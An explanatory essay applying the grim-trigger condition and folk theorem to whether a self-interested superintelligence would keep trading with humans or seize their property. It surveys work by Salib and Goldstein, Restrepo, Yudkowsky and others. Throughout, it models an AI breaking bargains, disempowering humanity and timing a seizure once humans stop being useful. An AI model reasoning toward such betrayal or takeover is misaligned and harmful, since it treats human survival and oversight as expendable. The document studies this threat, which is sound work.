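# How Patient a Superintelligence Must Be to Keep Bargains with Humans: The Grim-Trigger Condition

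## How the patience condition is derived

In game theory, the grim-trigger condition gives the minimum patience a self-interested player needs to do better by keeping a bargain than by breaking it, when the only penalty for breaking it is that the other side never cooperates again. Economists use it to explain how rival firms can keep prices high without a legally enforceable contract. Scholars of international politics apply the same reasoning to treaties, since no authority above states can make them comply. The condition applies equally to a bargain between humans and a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly everything.

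Suppose a superintelligence cares only about its own goals and could take human property by force, and that humans can punish it for breaking a promise only by refusing to deal with it again. It might still keep its promises if it values trading with them. If trade benefits it every year, a breach forfeits the gains of all later years, and a patient enough system would count that loss as larger than whatever it could seize at once. We can derive exactly how patient it must be from a small table of payoffs and the sum of a geometric series.

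### A single round

The table comes from the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, when they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to confess against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also describes it as a trade, which is closer to a bargain. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each decides separately whether to hand over their cap. Both would gain from a swap, but each does better by keeping their cap whatever the other does, because two caps are better than one and one is better than none.

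In numbers, with cooperating as handing over the cap and cheating as keeping it, a player's payoff in one round might look like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 (reward, R) | 0 (sucker's payoff, S) |
| **Player cheats** | 5 (temptation, T) | 1 (punishment, P) |

These values are standard, and the course slides *Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, use the same four. Any numbers with T > R > P > S make the same kind of game. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 by cheating and 3 by cooperating. If the partner cheats, the player gets 1 by cheating and 0 by cooperating. So two self-interested players both cheat and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual cheating is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing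 alone.

Letting one side deliver first does not solve the problem. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's labour, but the one who gets help today has no selfish reason to return it tomorrow. The other foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

### Repetition and the discount factor

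Hume's farmers would have more reason to help if they expected to be neighbours for thirty more harvests. In half a page of written comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment, John Nash made this point and anticipated much of the later theory. He distinguished a game with a known number of rounds from one with no fixed end, and noted that the open-ended game could have either a fixed chance of stopping after each round or a fixed rate of interest on payoffs. He also described the strategy now called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other side cheats once and then never cooperate again.

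A player compares a gain today with losses spread over the future by using a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff received one period later. With δ = 0.6, a payoff of 3 next period is worth 1.8 now, and the same payoff a period after that is worth 1.08. A higher δ means a more patient player. Economists often state patience as a discount rate, ρ, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of 5% a period corresponds to a δ of about 0.95.

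An endless stream of equal payoffs has a finite value under discounting. Let V be the value of receiving 1 in every period. The stream consists of 1 now plus the same stream starting one period later, which is worth δV today. So V = 1 + δV, which gives V = 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.6, V is 2.5, and a payoff of 3 in every period is worth 7.5.

A player may discount future payoffs out of impatience, and also because the relationship may end for reasons other than cheating. The two effects multiply. If a player values next period's payoff at 0.95 of today's, and the chance that there will be a next period is 0.8, then the effective δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The online chapter *Repeated Games*, in its example of two firms that bid against each other with the same four payoffs, states that the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ) when δ is only the chance of another round. A δ of 0.5 therefore means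 two rounds on average, and a δ of 0.9 means ten. Even an AI system with no impatience would discount future trade with humans if it thought that someone might shut it down or that the humans might not survive.

### The threshold

Now let both players follow grim trigger, and consider one of them deciding whether to cheat. A player who cooperates gets R in this period and in every later one:

Keeping the bargain: R/(1 − δ)

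A player who cheats gets T in this period. From the next period on the partner cheats forever, and the best reply to that is to cheat too, so the player gets P in every later period. That stream begins one period from now, so one extra factor of δ applies to it:

Cheating once: T + δP/(1 − δ)

The bargain holds if the value of keeping it is at least as large as the value of cheating. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) clears the fractions:

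R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP

Gathering the terms in δ gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and hence

δ ≥ δ* = (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, δ* = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.6, keeping the bargain is worth more than cheating (3/0.4 = 7.5 versus 5 + 0.6/0.4 = 6.5). At δ = 0.4, it is worth less (3/0.6 = 5 versus 5 + 0.4/0.6, about 5.67). At δ = 0.5, both are worth 6.

The discount rate gives a version that is easier to reason with. A cheater gains T − R once and then loses R − P in every later period. A perpetual loss of R − P that starts next period has a present value of (R − P)/ρ, by the same formula that prices a perpetual bond. Cheating fails to pay when that value is at least T − R, so the highest discount rate at which the bargain survives is ρ* = (R − P)/(T − R). For the standard payoffs this is 2/2, or 100% a period, which matches a δ of 0.5. Changing one payoff at a time moves the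 threshold a good deal:

| T | R | P | Patience threshold δ* | Highest discount rate ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 300% |

The threshold rises with the payoff from cheating and falls with the payoff from cooperating. A milder punishment also raises it, because a player who does almost as well without the partner has little to lose. The formula doesn't include the sucker's payoff, though that payoff matters a great deal to a player who doubts that the partner will cooperate.

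The two players can have different payoffs and different levels of patience. Each has its own T, R and P, and therefore its own threshold, and the bargain lasts only if each player is patient enough to meet its own threshold. A superintelligence might have a very large T and an R barely above its P, which would make its threshold high.

### Why one deviation is enough to check

The derivation compared cooperating forever with cheating in the current period. A player has many other options, such as cheating in the tenth period, cheating immediately and trying to make peace afterward, or cheating on and off forever. None of them does better than the better of the two plans already compared.

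In a game with constant payoffs and no last round, a player in the tenth period who has not yet cheated faces the same choice as in the first. Seen from the first period, the gain from cheating in the tenth is the gain from cheating immediately multiplied by δ⁹, which is positive, so waiting cannot turn a loss into a gain. At δ = 0.6, cheating now loses 1.0 and cheating next period loses 0.6. At δ = 0.4, cheating now gains about 0.67 and cheating next period gains about 0.27. A player for whom cheating pays should therefore cheat at once, and a player for whom it does not pay today will not gain by cheating later. Trying to make peace after cheating does not help either, because the partner will cheat forever whatever happens, so a round of cooperation brings 0 instead of 1 and changes nothing afterwards.

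The same logic applies to every repeated game with discounting, and game theorists call it the one-shot deviation principle. If no single departure from the strategy ever pays, then removing the last departure from a plan with several leaves the player no worse off. Removing the rest one at a time, from last to first, gives back the original strategy, so the plan can't have been better. A plan with infinitely many departures has no last one, but because δ is below 1, payoffs far enough in the future add almost nothing to the total. So if such a plan beat the strategy, a version that returned to the strategy after some distant date would beat it too, which the argument for finitely many departures rules out.

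### Threats that a player would carry out

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' strategies have to be best replies to each other only in the situations that actually arise. If both players use grim trigger and are patient enough, nobody cheats, so nobody ever has to carry out the threat. The equilibrium could therefore depend on an empty threat. Reinhard Selten's stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, rules this out by requiring the strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible history, including those the players never expect to reach.

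Grim trigger passes this test when δ is at least 0.5. If nobody has cheated yet, each player faces the comparison above and cooperates at that level of patience. If somebody has cheated, each player expects the other to cheat in every later round, so the best reply is also to cheat, which earns 1 a round instead of 0. This punishment repeats the one-round equilibrium, so neither player gains by departing from it alone.

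Tit for tat is the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but it fails Selten's test. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players cheats once by mistake. If the other retaliates as the strategy requires, the two take turns cheating each other, and the retaliator receives 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on forever. At δ = 0.8 that stream is worth about 13.9, whereas letting the offence pass restores mutual cooperation, worth 15. A patient player would therefore rather not retaliate, and a partner who knows this has less reason not to cheat.

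With the standard payoffs, no threat is more severe than grim trigger, because a player can always secure at least 1 a round by cheating in every round. So when δ is under 0.5, no strategy can sustain mutual cooperation in every round. Players can still sustain some less rewarding arrangements. If they take turns cheating while the other cooperates, each averages 2.5 a round. The player due to receive 0 will accept it when δ is at least 0.25, because accepting brings 5 in the next round and refusing would end the rotation.

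### What Friedman and the folk theorem established

The result for the prisoner's dilemma is one case of a general one. Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) considers any infinitely repeated game and any outcome that gives every player more than some one-round Nash equilibrium does. It shows that the players can sustain that outcome in equilibrium if they discount the future little enough. They play the agreed actions until someone departs from them, then play the one-round equilibrium forever. Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) points out that Friedman dealt explicitly only with Nash equilibria of the repeated game, but that these strategies also meet the stricter, subgame-perfect standard.

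The folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it, can support more outcomes than Friedman's theorem. It uses a lower limit on each player's payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. Any feasible outcome that gives every player more than this floor can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. In some games the floor is well below the one-round equilibrium payoff. For example, rival firms that choose how much to produce can flood the market and push a competitor's profit below its usual level. This threat is harsher than Friedman's, so it supports more outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the floor and the one-round equilibrium payoff are both 1, so the two theorems cover the same outcomes.

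Harsher threats bring back the problem of credibility, because carrying them out can hurt the punisher, as when a firm floods a market. Fudenberg and Maskin solved this with punishments that last a set number of rounds, after which the players return to the agreed outcome. A player who fails to carry out a punishment is punished next. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that with two players, the folk theorem then always holds in its subgame-perfect form. With three or more players, they needed a further condition so that the group could reward those who carried out a punishment. This complication matters for any bargain in which one side consists of many separate people and governments.

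Both theorems show which outcomes are possible among patient players, not which will occur. Permanent mutual cheating remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, even 0.99, because a player who expects the partner to cheat in every round can do no better than to cheat too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result for patient players: for any fraction between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate with each other in that fraction of rounds. At δ = 0.6, two players who trust each other get 7.5 apiece, and two equally patient players who distrust each other get 2.5 in the same game. The pairs differ only in what each player expects of the other, which the formula for δ* does not include. Steady cooperation is therefore impossible when δ is below δ* and possible, but not guaranteed, when δ is above it. In laboratory games, δ must exceed δ* by some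 margin before most people cooperate.

### Assumptions behind the formula

The derivation relied on T, R and P being the same in every period. If the temptation payoff T rises from 5 to 50 while R and P stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 47/49, about 0.96. A player with a δ of 0.9 who had kept the bargain for years would then break it. A partner who foresaw the rise would have reason to cheat one round earlier, since the punishment would come anyway.

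Cooperation also fails when both players know which round is the last. In that round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both cheat. In the round before it, both know that the other will cheat next whatever they do, so they cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even a known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough, as the philosopher Gregory Kavka observed in 1983. If both sides can foresee a date after which trade with humans will be worthless to a superintelligence, that date acts as a known last round.

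People do not play this way in long games of fixed length. They cooperate about as much as in open-ended games until the last few rounds. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that this can be rational if a player has even a small suspicion that the partner is committed to tit for tat. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a tiny probability of irrationality can support any outcome that the folk theorem allows, not just cooperation, depending on which kind of irrationality the players suspect. A superintelligence that could model its human partners closely might have fewer doubts about them, in which case the argument from the last round would apply more strongly to it than to people.

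The grim-trigger condition also assumes that the partner notices a breach at once. If a breach stays hidden for k periods, the cheater collects T in each of them before punishment starts, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the standard payoffs, the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.71 if detection takes two periods, and to 0.94 if it takes twelve. A single false alarm also ends the trade for good under grim trigger, so any chance of a misreading shortens the expected relationship and lowers the effective δ for both sides.

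Finally, the punisher has to carry out the punishment. Subgame perfection guarantees that neither player would abandon it alone, but they could agree to abandon it together. After a breach under grim trigger, both get 1 a round when they could get 3 by cooperating. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that a punishment which also hurts the punisher may never happen if the players can talk after the breach, and show that in many games this strictly limits the cooperation players can sustain. If the players go back to cooperating after one round of punishment, the cheater gains 2 now and loses 2 one round later, so cheating is worthwhile at any δ below 1. If the punishment lasts two rounds, the δ needed to deter cheating is about 0.62, and for three rounds it is about 0.54, close to the 0.5 needed when the punishment never ends.

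## The threshold when humans have little to sell and much to take

With payoffs of 5 for cheating, 3 for cooperating and 1 once cooperation ends, a player who values next year's payoff at half of this year's is patient enough to keep a bargain. A superintelligence that could take everything people own would face a much larger temptation to cheat, and it might gain little by keeping the bargain. The patience it needs depends on only two quantities, the yearly value of trading with humans and the value of what they own.

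### One ratio

Suppose the superintelligence can produce 1,000 units a year of whatever it wants without any help. Trading with humans raises that to 1,001. If it takes all human property instead, it gets 100 units on top of its own 1,000 that year, then 1,000 in every later year, because nobody will trade with it again. So T is 1,100, R is 1,001 and P is 1,000. The threshold depends only on differences between payoffs, so we can subtract the 1,000 units the superintelligence would have without humans from each, which makes T 100, R 1 and P 0.

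Let g be the trade value, meaning what the superintelligence gains each year from trading with humans. Let A be the seizable assets, meaning the one-time value to it of taking everything they own, after deducting the cost of the fighting and whatever the fighting destroys. Then T = A, R = g and P = 0, and the threshold becomes

δ* = (A − g)/A = 1 − g/A

The highest discount rate at which the bargain survives is

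ρ* = g/(A − g)

When g is small next to A, this threshold is approximately g/A, the yearly value of trade divided by the value of the assets. Leaving the assets in human hands is like holding a property worth A that pays g a year, which makes sense only if the yield is at least the return the owner demands. In the example the yield is about 1%, so a superintelligence that discounts the future at 2% a year would do better to seize the assets.

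The table gives the threshold for several ratios. The last column shows how many years away a payoff must be for a superintelligence exactly at the threshold to value it half as much as the same payoff today.

| Trade value over assets (g/A) | Patience threshold δ* | Highest yearly discount rate ρ* | Years until a payoff counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 100% | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.9 | 11% | 6.6 |
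| 1/100 | 0.99 | 1.01% | 69 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 693 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.0001% | 693,000 |

For comparison, someone who discounts at 5% a year halves the weight of a payoff for about every 14 years it is delayed. That person is patient enough to keep the bargain at a ratio of 1/10 but far too impatient at 1/100.

Subtracting the threshold from 1 shows how each payoff moves it:

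1 − δ* = (R − P)/(T − P)

The left side is how impatient the superintelligence can be and still keep the bargain. When P is zero, it equals g/A, so halving the trade value or doubling the assets halves it. If g/A starts at 1/100, either change raises the threshold from 0.99 to 0.995. This doubles, from 69 years to 138, how far away a payoff can be and still have to count for half its immediate value.

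P might not be zero, though. Under grim trigger, we assume that the superintelligence gets nothing more from humans after a breach, but a system strong enough to take their property might also be able to make them work. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody has to pay people whom they can force to produce. If forced labour brought half the value of free trade, the gap between 1 and the lowest discount factor that sustains the bargain would shrink by about half. If it brought the full value, no discount factor below 1 would sustain the bargain.

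### Scale, speed and early endings

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) disputes the argument, made by some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system holds so much more. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth by giving up that fraction of the light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay.

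The formula supports Yudkowsky's argument here, because A and g enter it only as a ratio. If human assets are worth 100 to the superintelligence and trade is worth 1 a year, the threshold is 0.99 whether its own income is a thousand or a trillion. A very rich system may care less about each extra unit, but this applies to units from trade as well as units from seizure. The triviality of human property to it would protect humans only if trade with them were less trivial.

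More frequent trade doesn't help either, although it does in most repeated games. A firm that undercuts a rival's prices profits only until the rival responds, so shorter rounds make cheating less attractive. But a seizure takes everything at once, however short the round. With A at 100 and g at 1 a year, monthly trade brings 1/12 a month, so the monthly threshold is 1 − 1/1,200, or about 0.99917. Compounded over twelve months, that is about 0.990, the same yearly threshold as before.

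A system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person faces the same yearly condition, because it still gains g in each calendar year and can still take A. Its discount rate might differ, however, if its impatience follows its own sense of time. Suppose it discounts by 1% for each of the hundred years it experiences in a calendar year. A payoff one calendar year away would then count for only 37% of its value, far short of 99%.

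A chance that the relationship will end has the same effect as impatience, so a 1% yearly risk of shutdown, or of a rival AI taking the human assets first, counts as 1% impatience. At a ratio of 1/100, that risk alone puts even a perfectly patient superintelligence at the threshold, and any added impatience would lead it to seize the assets. At a ratio of 1/1,000, a yearly risk of 0.1% is enough to reach the threshold.

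The risk counts this way only if it would also put the assets out of reach. If human skills might become worthless next year but human property would still be there to take, the superintelligence could wait and seize the property then. By waiting, it would get A a year later but gain g in the meantime, which is the same tradeoff it already faced.

### The case for trading with humans

Whether any realistic level of patience would be enough therefore depends on how large g could be. The main argument that g could stay large even after AI systems surpass people at everything relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at producing every good.

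Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that trade with people becomes worth more to them than conflict. They illustrate comparative advantage with a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would need an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost billing, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. That $200, the difference between the value of Alice's half hour and Betty's fee, corresponds to g.

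Salib and Goldstein expect an AI that can copy itself to run short of resources such as chips or energy, rather than time as Alice does. They imagine a system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which has too few chips. Any computing it used to steer a maintenance robot would be unavailable for finding primes. It might therefore pay people to look after its servers, using energy or vaccine formulas that it could easily provide. Henry Thompson (2026) similarly argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that a superintelligence might leave zinc production to humans because its processing power would be better used for designing nanomachines or for interstellar engineering.

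Salib and Goldstein attach two conditions. The AI must be short of something that human workers use little of, and it must have valuable uses for every extra unit. Chips could meet the first condition, since people do not need them to live, but energy would not. An AI short of energy would do better to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

The authors also acknowledge that trade in resources is temporary. A superintelligence might buy land or minerals from people to avoid a destructive fight over them, but once it owns the resources, further trade depends on human labour.

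### What comparative advantage leaves out

The theorem compares trading with being left alone, not with conquest. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI*, another LessWrong post, observes that the theorem assumes both parties can choose to be left alone, so it cannot rule out that one of them would do better by killing the other and taking its goods. In the notation here, comparative advantage can show that g is above zero, but not how g compares with A.

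One objection in the post is that the argument would prove too much, since humans don't trade with ants. Another commenter replies that the obstacle is communication, not the gap in power. People would supply mosquitoes with stored blood if they stopped biting, and this might well cost less than exterminating them, but mosquitoes can't make agreements. A superintelligence could talk to humans, so the ants are a poor precedent. The reply shows that very unequal parties can have profitable deals to make, which Yudkowsky does not deny, but it doesn't settle whether those deals are worth more than the property the stronger party could take.

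Yudkowsky's objection concerns the price of what humans sell. Arnault will pay $77 for a biscuit only if he values it at more than $77 and can't buy it for less elsewhere. Other suppliers matter because g is the gain from trading with humans over doing without them. If Alice could run a copy of herself for half an hour at a cost of $5, Betty's services would be worth at most $5 to her, however high Alice's billing rate.

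His second example shows how the gains can be divided. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Freedonia is faster at both, but making a hot dog takes it as much labour as making 2.25 buns, against 1.5 in Sylvania, so both countries gain at any exchange rate in between. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours instead of 26 for the same food. At 1.5 buns per hot dog it would save 3 hours, and at 2.25 it would save nothing.

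The more powerful party may be near the bottom of that range. Restrepo (2025) notes in *We Won't be Missed* that a large enough country keeps making both goods, and its own costs set the price. If Freedonia were vast, hot dogs would sell for 2.25 buns and Sylvania would get the whole gain. Ordinary trade with a superintelligence could therefore be excellent for humans while giving the superintelligence almost no reason to continue it.

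### What human work might be worth

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all useful work with computers, given enough computing power. He assumes that computing power keeps growing. In the model, a person who does a job frees the computing power a machine would have needed for it, and in the long run the person's wage settles at the value of that computing power. If matching a nurse takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the nurse's long-run wage is the value of that much capacity.

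Restrepo shows that machines cannot leave any essential job entirely to people for long, despite what comparative advantage might suggest. The amount of human work is fixed, so an economy that relied on people for something essential would eventually stop growing unless machines did that work too. People might keep non-essential work, such as crafts or hospitality, but it would pay less than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, because machines would take over any work that paid more.

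In Restrepo's model, human work keeps a positive price, and total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI. The proof is that people could always set up a zone without AGI and earn there what they earned before.

In the long run, total output is what the computers produce plus what human skills add, and competitive wages pay people exactly what they add. The owner of the computers therefore earns the same whether or not people work, so a superintelligence that owned all the computers and paid competitive wages would have a g of zero. If it had no competitors, it could push wages down, but no lower than what people could earn by working among themselves. The most it could keep is the value of the computing power their work saves minus what they could earn among themselves.

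Restrepo puts the peak capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and gives estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. At the upper estimate, eight billion people have millions of times the capacity of all existing computers. But Restrepo also cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴ for computers, to which all of humanity would add less than one part in 10²⁶.

This collapse in labour's share of output does not by itself raise the patience threshold, because g/A doesn't include the size of the wider economy. If human property stayed constant while a machine economy grew up around it, g/A could hold steady. It would fall if people owned land, companies and data centres whose value grew with the economy while the value of their labour did not. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes an economy in which humans and AI systems both accumulate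 physical capital while human input becomes irrelevant in the limit. In the paper, this dual economy lasts only as long as the AI respects human property rights. But the AI would need more patience to keep respecting those rights as people became richer.

Some research gives reasons to expect a larger g. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adapts Restrepo's model by assuming that physical work takes far more computing to automate than mental work. Perception and movement come easily to people but can take several orders of magnitude more computing than mathematics or logic. If automating an essential physical task takes enough computing, people keep doing it for a long time, and they do it forever if computing power has a ceiling or no amount of it suffices. This is the most favourable case for the bargain, since a fixed supply of essential human work becomes more valuable as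 everything else grows. But it requires that at least one essential task never be automated, and a superintelligence would have strong reasons to find a way to automate it with less computing.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) argues that humans' advantage over AI is coordination. In its model, a worker with the same abilities as an AI saves a firm exactly the cost of one machine, but a better coordinator can be worth more, even when the AI far surpasses people in every field. In one example, the AI's competence rises from 4 to 12, compared with 6 for skilled workers and 1 for coordinators. The skilled workers are no longer employed, while the coordinators keep their jobs at lower pay. But the AI's coordination score stays at 0.2, compared with 0.9 for the human coordinators, which is hard to assume of a system that surpasses humans at nearly everything.

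In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that people pay for some things, such as sport, because humans do them. This demand could sustain a great deal of employment without raising g, because the buyers are other people. A superintelligence with goals of its own gains nothing from a football match, unless training on human writing has given it a taste for human performance, which Salib and Goldstein mention as a speculative possibility.

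Thompson and his coauthors also expect automation to be slow. They cite an estimate that for many visual tasks, employing people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. Slow automation would delay the fall in g but not stop it.

### What humans cost

People also use land, energy and materials that a superintelligence could put to other uses. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) models output as depending on labour, machinery and land, where AGI can add to the first two but not to the third. As more workers and machines share the same land, each extra worker adds less. If land's exponent in the production function is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both labour and machinery cuts wages in half, unless technology improves fast enough to compensate. Barnett thinks technology may improve fast enough for years, but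 not once innovation nears its physical limits. He puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

Comparative advantage does not ensure that humans can earn a living. It guarantees that some trade benefits both sides, but that trade could pay humans less than the price of food. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, whose owners did not always find it profitable to keep feeding them once cars arrived. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a more hopeful view. In its analysis, wages rise in the simplest models because human bodies will work as well as ever and machines are unlikely to be better at everything by the same proportion. But it also finds that wages could fall to zero.

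Restrepo and Barnett differ mainly over whether anything besides computing power and human skill is scarce. Restrepo accepts that his proof about wages fails if the zone without AGI has to compete for land or energy. He replies that people own the land too, so their wages and rents together would still rise. Barnett notes that people could live well on dividends or public support after their wages had collapsed. In both cases, human welfare would depend on property rather than work, and a superintelligence might seize that property. If wages fell below subsistence and people lived on rents, g would be close to zero and A would be large.

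Resources also go on producing after a seizure, which makes matters worse for the bargain than a one-time A suggests.

### An example in dollars

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and workers receive around half of it, or $60 trillion. The world's wealth is about $600 trillion, or about five years of output.

If people handed over everything they produced and asked for nothing in return, g/A would be 1/5, and the bargain would hold at any discount rate up to 25% a year. No real trade could reach this ceiling, because people need some of what they produce to live on. If the superintelligence gained as much each year as all the world's workers now earn, g/A would be 1/10 and the maximum discount rate 11%. If human work kept its present value and the superintelligence gained a tenth of that value after paying for the work, g would be $6 trillion a year and the maximum discount rate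 about 1%. A 1% yearly risk of shutdown would by itself bring the discount rate close to that limit.

If human work were also worth only a hundredth of what it is worth now, g would fall to $60 billion, and the highest discount rate at which the bargain holds would fall to 0.01% a year. The superintelligence would then have to value a payoff nearly 7,000 years away at least half as much as the same payoff today.

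A is as uncertain as g. Market prices reflect what things are worth to people, and a superintelligence might have no use for houses, brands or office towers. If only a tenth of human wealth were useful to it, the maximum discount rate in the $6 trillion case would be 11% instead of 1%. But it might value land, power stations and chip factories at far more than their current price. If that made A ten times as large, the maximum would fall to 0.1%.

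The example also holds everything constant over time. If human property grows while the value of human work does not, the ratio of what can be taken to what can be traded rises every year, and a superintelligence that leaves people alone today may only be waiting until there is more to take. If it can foresee when humans will stop being useful, that point would also act as a known last round. Its patience is a guess too. Henry Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to give the future far more weight than a human would, but he infers this from incentives, not from observing any system.

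## Published models of a superintelligence that can trade or seize

Several authors have modelled an AI that can either trade with people or take what they own, and they reach opposite conclusions. Some expect trade to keep the peace, while others expect the AI to tax people, stop needing them, or break its word as soon as it can. They disagree mostly about what the AI gains each period by leaving people alone and what it would get after a seizure. Only Thompson states his result as a threshold on patience. The other thresholds below are this report's own calculations, made by putting each model's payoffs into the grim-trigger formula.

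### Trading enough times

Salib and Goldstein start from a world in which AI systems have no legal rights, and humans and an AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. An attack also ends the game, because the winner destroys the loser or permanently disempowers it.

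They then let humans and the AI make contracts. A court could not enforce a promise not to wipe out the other side, since nobody would be left to sue, but it could enforce a sale of computing power or of a vaccine. Each contract that both sides honour earns each side 3, and they can make another in the next round. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. The calculation leaves out discounting, which according to a footnote would in general "simply mean more iterations were required".

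That is true only for a very patient player. At a discount factor of δ, an endless stream of 3 a round is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. At δ = 0.999 that is 3,000, so an AI that traded with humans forever would never make up for the 5,000 it passed up. The stream is worth 5,000 at δ = 0.9994, which is also the threshold the grim-trigger formula gives for a temptation of 5,000, a reward of 3 and a punishment of 0.

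| Discount factor per round | Most that endless trade can be worth | Rounds until trade has paid more than 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | no limit | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | never |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | never |
| 0.99 | 300 | never |

The length of a round, which the paper does not specify, determines how demanding the 0.9994 threshold is. With one round a year, the AI could discount the future by no more than 0.06% a year. With one round a day, trade would yield 1,095 a year, and the bargain would hold at a discount rate of up to about 24% a year. Splitting a fixed amount of yearly trade into smaller deals does not help, as we saw, but here each extra round adds another 3 to the yearly total. Choosing a number of rounds per year therefore means assuming a value for g, the yearly value of trade. Salib and Goldstein call their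 numbers schematic and do not estimate how g compares with the gains from an attack.

Fear of being attacked raises the threshold a little further. Even with contracts, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0. An AI that thought humans were equally likely to attack or trade would get 3,000 on average by attacking. To match that, trade would have to be worth 6,000 when humans also trade, which requires a δ of 0.9995.

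### What past trade is worth

The model also makes trade look safer than it is, because the 5,000 a player gets for attacking is its total payoff for the whole game and replaces everything it has earned so far. After 2,000 rounds of trade the AI has earned 6,000, so it would seem to lose 1,000 by attacking, and more with every further round.

But an AI that had bought chips through trade would normally keep them after an attack, so it would have its 6,000 and the 5,000 as well. If it went on trading, it would have the same 6,000 plus whatever later trade brought. The 6,000 cancels out, so the AI faces the same choice in round 2,001 as in round 1. Without discounting, humans are safe only while at least 1,667 rounds remain, however many have passed.

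The paper's appendix solves a three-round version with smaller numbers. Each round of mutual cooperation adds 4, and a player who ends the game while the other does not gets a total of 10. Three rounds of cooperation bring 12, so both sides cooperate to the end. If the AI could keep its earlier earnings after attacking, it would enter the third round with 8 and finish with 18 by attacking or 12 by cooperating, so it would attack. Humans can foresee this, so cooperation would fail in the first two rounds as well. With the same payoffs and no last round, the formula gives a threshold of (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that cooperation requires a game without a predetermined number of rounds. Their three-round example is an exception only because an attack cancels past earnings.

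The assumption would make sense if a war destroyed much of what the AI owned, because a rich AI would then have more to lose than a poor one. This could be true of an AI that humans could hurt badly, the kind Salib and Goldstein mainly have in mind. They set aside "high-power" systems, which could reliably overpower humanity, as "too strong to do much about".

### How much power is too much

In one published example of the costs of conflict, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40% of the total from fighting. An AI that already held half would lose by attacking, so it would keep the peace at any discount factor. If it were certain to win, it would end up with 80%, a gain of 30 percentage points. If it could also win without destroying anything, it would gain the entire human half. The temptation to attack thus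 grows with the AI's power even when human property stays the same.

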